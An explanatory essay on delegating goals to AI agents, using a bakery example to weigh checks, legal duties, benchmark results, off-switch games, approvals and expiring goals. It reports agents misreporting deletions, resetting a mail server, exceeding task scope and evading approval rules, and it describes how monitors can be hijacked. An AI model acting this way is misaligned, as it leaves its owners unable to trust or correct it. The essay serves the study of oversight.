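Delegating a goal often leaves people better able to get what they want. A bakery owner who no longer spends part of each morning planning deliveries can design wedding cakes instead, or go home earlier. Shavit and colleagues point out that agents can also do work their users can't, such as writing specialised code, then running it and fixing whatever fails. In their radiology example, software that only classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly faster. An agent that also wrote reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions would leave the radiologist time for many more patients. They don't claim that such benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse.

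### What a check is worth

Suppose planning the day's deliveries by hand takes £20 of the owner's time, and the owner never makes a mistake. An agent can do the planning for nothing, but now and then it produces a bad plan, which costs the bakery £400. Checking a plan costs £5 and catches 90% of the bad ones. If *r* is the share of plans that are bad and *C* is what a bad plan costs, the average daily costs are

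checking: 5 + 0.1 × r × C

not checking: r × C

| Share of plans that are bad | Cost of a bad plan | Plan by hand | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £400 | £20 | £5.80 | £8 |
| 0.5% | £400 | £20 | £5.20 | £2 |
| 0.5% | £40,000 | £20 | £25 | £200 |

A £5 check that prevents an average loss of £360 per bad plan pays for itself when more than about 1.4% of plans are bad (5/360). If 2% are bad, the check prevents an average loss of £7.20 per plan checked. If 0.5% are bad, it prevents only £1.80.

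If a bad plan costs £40,000, delegating with a check is much cheaper than delegating without one, but planning by hand is cheaper still. Even with checks, a bad plan gets through one day in 2,000, which costs an average of £20 a day. This comparison assumes that the owner never makes a bad plan. If the owner's plans also went wrong one day in 2,000, planning by hand would cost £40 a day, and delegating with a check would be cheaper.

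The owner could also set a spending limit that capped the loss from any plan at £400, which would cut the daily cost of delegating without a check from £200 to £2. When the stakes are very high, limiting what the agent can do may be worth more than inspecting what it proposes.

### What the sum leaves out

At a 0.5% error rate and £400 a mistake, the owner saves £3.20 a day by not checking. But people who stop checking may lose the skill to judge a plan, and this figure leaves out the value of that skill. The owner should ask whether staying able to judge a delivery plan is worth £3.20 a day. It may not be if the owner could easily hire another planner, but it probably is if nobody else in town remembers how to do the job.

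The calculation can also have a perverse result. If the owner has already become worse at spotting bad plans, so that checks catch 60% of them instead of 90%, then at a 2% error rate checking costs £8.20 a day and not checking costs £8. An owner who followed the calculation would stop checking, and would then get even worse at it.

The owner could compromise by checking one plan in five. At the 0.5% error rate this costs £2.64 a day, only 64p more than never checking, and it keeps the owner in practice. But it is a poor way to find out whether the agent has deteriorated. Even if the error rate rose to 2%, the owner would catch a bad plan only about once every nine months. Someone could occasionally slip in a deliberately bad plan, which would test much sooner whether the owner can still spot one, but wouldn't show whether the agent has deteriorated.

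The sum also assumes that the owner knows what a bad plan is. A flawless plan for delivering 300 cakes would pass a check for late vans and wrong addresses, but the bakery would still lose £1,500. The figures also leave out harm to anyone else, such as the neighbours the van wakes at five in the morning.

### Why people can check employees less

People who hire a lawyer or an estate agent rarely check everything either. They rely partly on the law, which requires these agents to act in the client's interest and lets the client sue if they don't. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this protection doesn't extend to AI. They consider four duties that American law imposes on people who act for others.

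*Loyalty* means serving only the client. Several companies, including the model's developer and the product's developer, influence how an AI agent behaves, and the user can't see most of their instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

*Disclosure* means telling the client what they would want to know. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they were still in its current session's context. Agents are also bad at estimating what a job will cost. The amount of text a model processes, which determines the bill, can differ by a factor of up to 30 between attempts at the same coding task.

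*Care* means being as competent as a reasonable person in the same job. That standard is fairly clear in law for a broker but unsettled for an AI agent. Another of Shapira and colleagues' agents reset an entire mail server to delete one email. An owner who used human employees' mistakes to estimate the harm from a bad plan would not have allowed for that.

*Obedience* means following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones. Agents often miss instructions when there are many constraints, and they sometimes take orders from strangers. In one case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before complying with someone else's request, but complied without doing so.

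Human agents also break these duties, and a more reliable model could fix some of the failures. Cheong and colleagues accept that the situation may be different in a year. Their point about liability should hold for longer. A dishonest broker risks losing money, reputation and even freedom, whereas an AI agent has none of these to lose. A court could instead punish the company behind the agent, but so many companies are involved that a user may struggle to prove which one caused the harm.

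They propose laws that divide responsibility among these companies, and logs that record when a provider's rules override a user's instructions. They think companies should tell users plainly that agents owe them no legal duty of loyalty, much as financial advisers already disclose whether they must put clients first. Until these protections exist, the bakery's owner has to rely on the safeguards built into the agent or set up around it.

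### Asking what the principal meant

An agent can ask before it acts. If the owner says "deliver as many cakes as you can", the agent might reply, "Even if the bakery loses money?" A good question protects the owner's choice of goal by drawing attention to a decision they didn't know they were making. Shavit and colleagues suggest training agents to notice when they are unsure what a user wants and to ask when the answer could change what they do. But too many questions make an agent tiresome to use and may force people to reveal private information, so they also suggest default assumptions, such as that users would rather keep their money.

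Relying on an agent to ask questions fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because nothing prompts it to ask. It also fails when the agent rarely asks, which was common among the 20 language models tested in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark measures how far models support human agency on six dimensions, with 500 simulated requests for each.

| Dimension | What the simulated user does | Average score |
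|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd priority, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, ahead of money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph containing one false claim | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 38.7% |
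| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and helped select the best ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault on a list. In the learning tests, for example, a reply lost 7 points for giving the complete answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The lowest score was zero. The percentages are averages across all the tests.

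Twelve of the 20 models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. An owner could hardly rely on it to ask.

The scores depend on debatable ideas about agency. When users asked for a decision, models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something, which lowered their scores. A friend might do the same, and someone who has thought hard about whether to leave a job may reasonably want a straight answer. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements, including that experienced users may prefer a useful guess to being asked a question.

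They also compared o3's grades with those of 468 people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human grade, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average grade from the others. So o3's grades were no further from the average than a typical person's, but people disagreed a good deal about what supports agency.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test, so these scores are no guide to what an owner would get today, but they show that performance can differ widely across dimensions. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at leaving people's unusual values alone, with 23.3%. On deferring decisions, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1, from the same company, scored 3.5%. More capable models didn't reliably score higher. A buyer who wants an agent that asks questions and leaves decisions to people would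 have to test for each behavior separately.

### Systems that are unsure of the goal

Developers can train an agent to ask questions, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would rather give it a reason to ask. In his approach, a machine tries to satisfy human preferences while uncertain what they are. Researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share the person's goal, but only the person knows it directly. CIRL is an older name for these games, and *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a simple one called the off-switch game.

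Suppose the agent is considering a half-price weekend. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be worth £100 to the owner and a 30% chance that it would cost them £200. The owner knows which. The agent can

- go ahead, which is worth 0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £200 = £10 on average;
- drop the idea, which is worth nothing;
- propose it and let the owner veto it, which is worth 0.7 × £100 = £70, because the owner will stop the sale if it would lose money.

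The agent does best by letting the owner decide. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of an action to the owner, then

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to someone who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. This preserves the owner's power to stop the agent without a rule forcing the agent to allow it.

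The result depends on the owner choosing well and the agent being unsure. If the agent is 99% certain that the sale is a good idea, going ahead is worth £97 and asking a perfect owner is worth £99. An owner who makes the wrong decision more than about 2% of the time would do worse than the agent, so the agent has a reason to ignore them. If the agent is certain because it has misunderstood what the owner values, the owner loses the veto when it matters most. When the agent and the owner have different information, telling the owner more can give the agent less reason to defer.

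The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls a version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to keep people around until they tell it the colour, after which it no longer needs them.

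People want an off switch because the machine might misunderstand what they want. One reply is that a machine that really understood would sometimes be right to ignore them, as good parents ignore a furious toddler who wishes them dead. This is reassuring only if the machine has understood correctly.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi tries to make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty about its task. The agent has five scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. Deference is weighted so much more heavily than the task that gains on the task can't make up for a loss of deference. The task score is also capped, because otherwise a high enough score could outweigh everything else. This avoids a weakness in Mitelut and colleagues' proposal to add an agency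 score to an agent's other objectives, where large enough gains on those objectives could outweigh a loss of agency.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these values would accept correction in the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and incomplete information. But the proof can't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding the scope of their tasks and did it anyway.

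### Targets instead of maxima

Much of the trouble with the cake instruction comes from the word "maximise". A group of researchers is developing *aspiration-based* designs, in which an agent aims for a set value instead of the highest one it can reach. The owner might ask for an average of 100 deliveries a day. Asking for "at least 100" wouldn't work, because an agent could satisfy that by maximising.

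In the simplest version, the agent works out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. If the target lies between them, it can always hit the target, provided its predictions are correct. At each step it finds one option that would fall short and one that would overshoot, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. If its options are 90 deliveries and 130, it chooses 90 three times out of four and averages 100. On the curve used earlier, this is worth £485 a day to the owner, only £15 less than the best possible result.

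Getting the average right isn't enough. An agent that tossed a coin each morning to choose between no cakes and 200 would also average 100, and the owner would earn nothing on either kind of day. The researchers give another example, in which an agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore want agents to avoid extreme options. That is easier with a target than with a maximum, because usually only one or a few plans reach the maximum, while many meet a target and the agent can choose a cautious one.

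A target has the same weaknesses as a cap on deliveries, since the owner still has to know the right number and cupcakes still count as cakes. The approach also requires people to write the agent's decision procedure by hand. Most current agents get theirs from training a language model, so an owner can't simply add this safeguard.

### Approvals, records and the off switch

Other safeguards in Shavit and colleagues' paper work with existing agents. One is to require a person's approval before an agent does anything where even a small chance of error is too much, such as making a large, irreversible payment. This lets the owner prevent a mistake only if they understand what they are approving. Someone who gets fifty requests a day will probably approve them without much thought. Shavit and colleagues raise the idea of a minimum review time, which would slow people down but couldn't make them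 pay attention.

An agent might also get around the rule. An agent that can't place orders but can send emails could persuade an employee to place one. Shavit and colleagues suggest limiting agents to channels that someone monitors, and warn that current methods of isolating agents may not contain very capable ones.

For decisions that are easy to reverse, one recommendation is to keep a record of everything the agent has done, which the owner can read afterwards. This keeps the owner partly aware of the agent's actions without delaying the work. It fails if the record is too long to read, and the agent's stated reasons may not match how it reached a decision. A second AI system could read the record instead, but this may double the running costs. Malicious text that takes over the first system could also take over the second when it reads the same text.

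The last resort is to switch the agent off. Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to withdraw a single permission, such as access to a bank account, as well as stop the agent completely. Stopping it should also stop any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If it has sent only two of five meeting invitations, two people may turn up to a meeting that isn't happening. The agent should therefore prepare a fallback before it begins, such as an automatic message to anyone it has invited.

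People also need to be able to manage without the agent. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with just enough staff to handle those cases. If every chatbot failed at once, lending would stop. Similarly, the bakery's owner can use the off switch freely only if someone can still plan tomorrow's deliveries. This is another reason to pay £3.20 a day for checks that wouldn't otherwise be worth the money.

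### Goals that expire

Shavit and colleagues also suggest that agents should "time out" at intervals until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them, to prevent accidents when an agent runs for longer than anyone intended. When the bakery's agent added 20 deliveries a day until it reached 300, thirty days without attention cost the owner £30,700. If the agent's authority had expired after seven days, the bakery would have made a profit of £1,680 over the week, less than half of what 100 deliveries a day would have earned.

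An expiry date could also keep the owner in practice at deciding what the bakery is for, which the other safeguards mostly don't do. Approvals and records bring the agent's actions to the owner's attention, while an expiry date can make the owner reconsider the goal, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

It will do little of this if the owner can renew everything with one click. Asking the owner to write the instruction again without looking at the old one would work better. Comparing the two versions would also show whether the owner's wishes had changed. A family that asked for "varied dinners" two years ago might notice that it now asks for curry. The family would still have to decide whether the change was bad.

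The right interval between renewals depends on how fast things can go wrong and how much harm an interruption would do. Weekly renewal suits an agent that handles cake deliveries better than one that manages a hospital's oxygen supply, which could kill someone if it stopped because nobody had clicked a button. Monthly reviews with no automatic stop would be safer for the hospital.

### Whether to hand over agency at all

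These safeguards limit what people give up when an agent acts for them. Some alignment researchers have asked whether people need to give it up at all. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or moral values. In an online exchange about Gabriel's article, the researcher Alex Flint objected that all six assume people will tell the system what they want in some form and then leave it to act. He called this assumption the *agency hand-off paradigm*.

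Flint compared his alternative to a parent with a child in a sand pit. The parent takes away a shard of glass but doesn't ask how the sand should look and then arrange it for the child. The child decides what to build, learns from it, and eventually no longer needs the parent. Flint wanted AI that would likewise leave people with more agency over time.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that people should use AI to gain time and safety while they work out what they want. But he pointed out that other people are building factories and armies while the child plays, and that the child will inherit nothing unless the parent fights for it. He thought AI systems would have to acquire resources on people's behalf and hand them over later, unless people coordinated to an extreme degree. The ten competing bakeries face a milder version of this problem.

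Two others thought that much existing research already avoided a complete hand-off. Evan Hubinger mentioned *microscope AI*, in which people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act. Rohin Shah pointed to Christiano's own version of corrigibility, which aims to leave people in effective control. Shah agreed that assistance games looked like a hand-off, which was one reason he preferred corrigibility.

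A participant called jbash rejected Flint's aim, arguing that humans aren't fit to run the world and that there is no reason to expect they ever will be. Children predictably grow up, but adults have talked about becoming wiser for as long as records exist and have made little progress. In jbash's view, societies do well partly because institutions restrain individuals, and a capable AI would have to keep restraining them.

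Another participant replied that this argument compared human rule with rule by a benevolent god that nobody knows how to build. If aligning AI is hard, trusting people to build a wise AI ruler is at least as risky as trusting them to rule. It makes more sense to add human control where alignment is difficult and delegate where people are incompetent. This seems the most useful answer for anyone deciding today, because they can consider each decision separately, as in the bakery's calculation.

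Flint partly agreed with jbash. He thought that more power would be bad for present-day humanity, and that if people never became wise enough, the AI should never fade away. That concession weakens his alternative, because someone has to judge when people are wise enough. If the AI makes that judgment, people have handed over one of the most important decisions there is. Christiano suggested leaving it to the people themselves once they had become wiser. That is better, but someone would still have to notice that they had become wiser.

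*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also rejects the idea that solving alignment means building systems to which people would happily give almost unlimited power. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* explains why a more modest aim might be safer. Even a minor flaw could be disastrous in a system that pursues its own long-term goals extremely hard, but a system that only has to follow instructions safely can tolerate more error.

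Those who want people to stay in charge needn't want as much control as possible. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that more control isn't always better, since self-control is a virtue but complete control over another person is wrong. He thinks wanting complete control over a robot becomes more troubling the more the robot resembles a human. This is hardly a worry for a delivery planner, but an owner who used the planner to time the bakers' every movement would gain control over them, and they would have good reason to object.

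*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, takes the opposite view, that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. It argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could decide quickly enough when technology is changing very fast. The systems should also keep reconsidering their values, because one that locked in this century's moral beliefs might preserve terrible mistakes. The post sets demanding conditions for the handoff: strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, stable preferences, and prior success in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

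If all of this were true, refusing to delegate could be a serious mistake, as Davidson also argues. But people would need to keep a good deal of judgement to find out. One proposed test is to ask professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, which requires philosophers who haven't let AI do their thinking for them. Even if the conditions were met once, people might not be able to take a decision back later.

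Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI systems with representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others. But voters do so for a few years at a time and can then choose someone else. One of the post's preferred routes is to give AI systems political rights, after which they could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. People could still vote, but they would be too few to vote the AI systems out.
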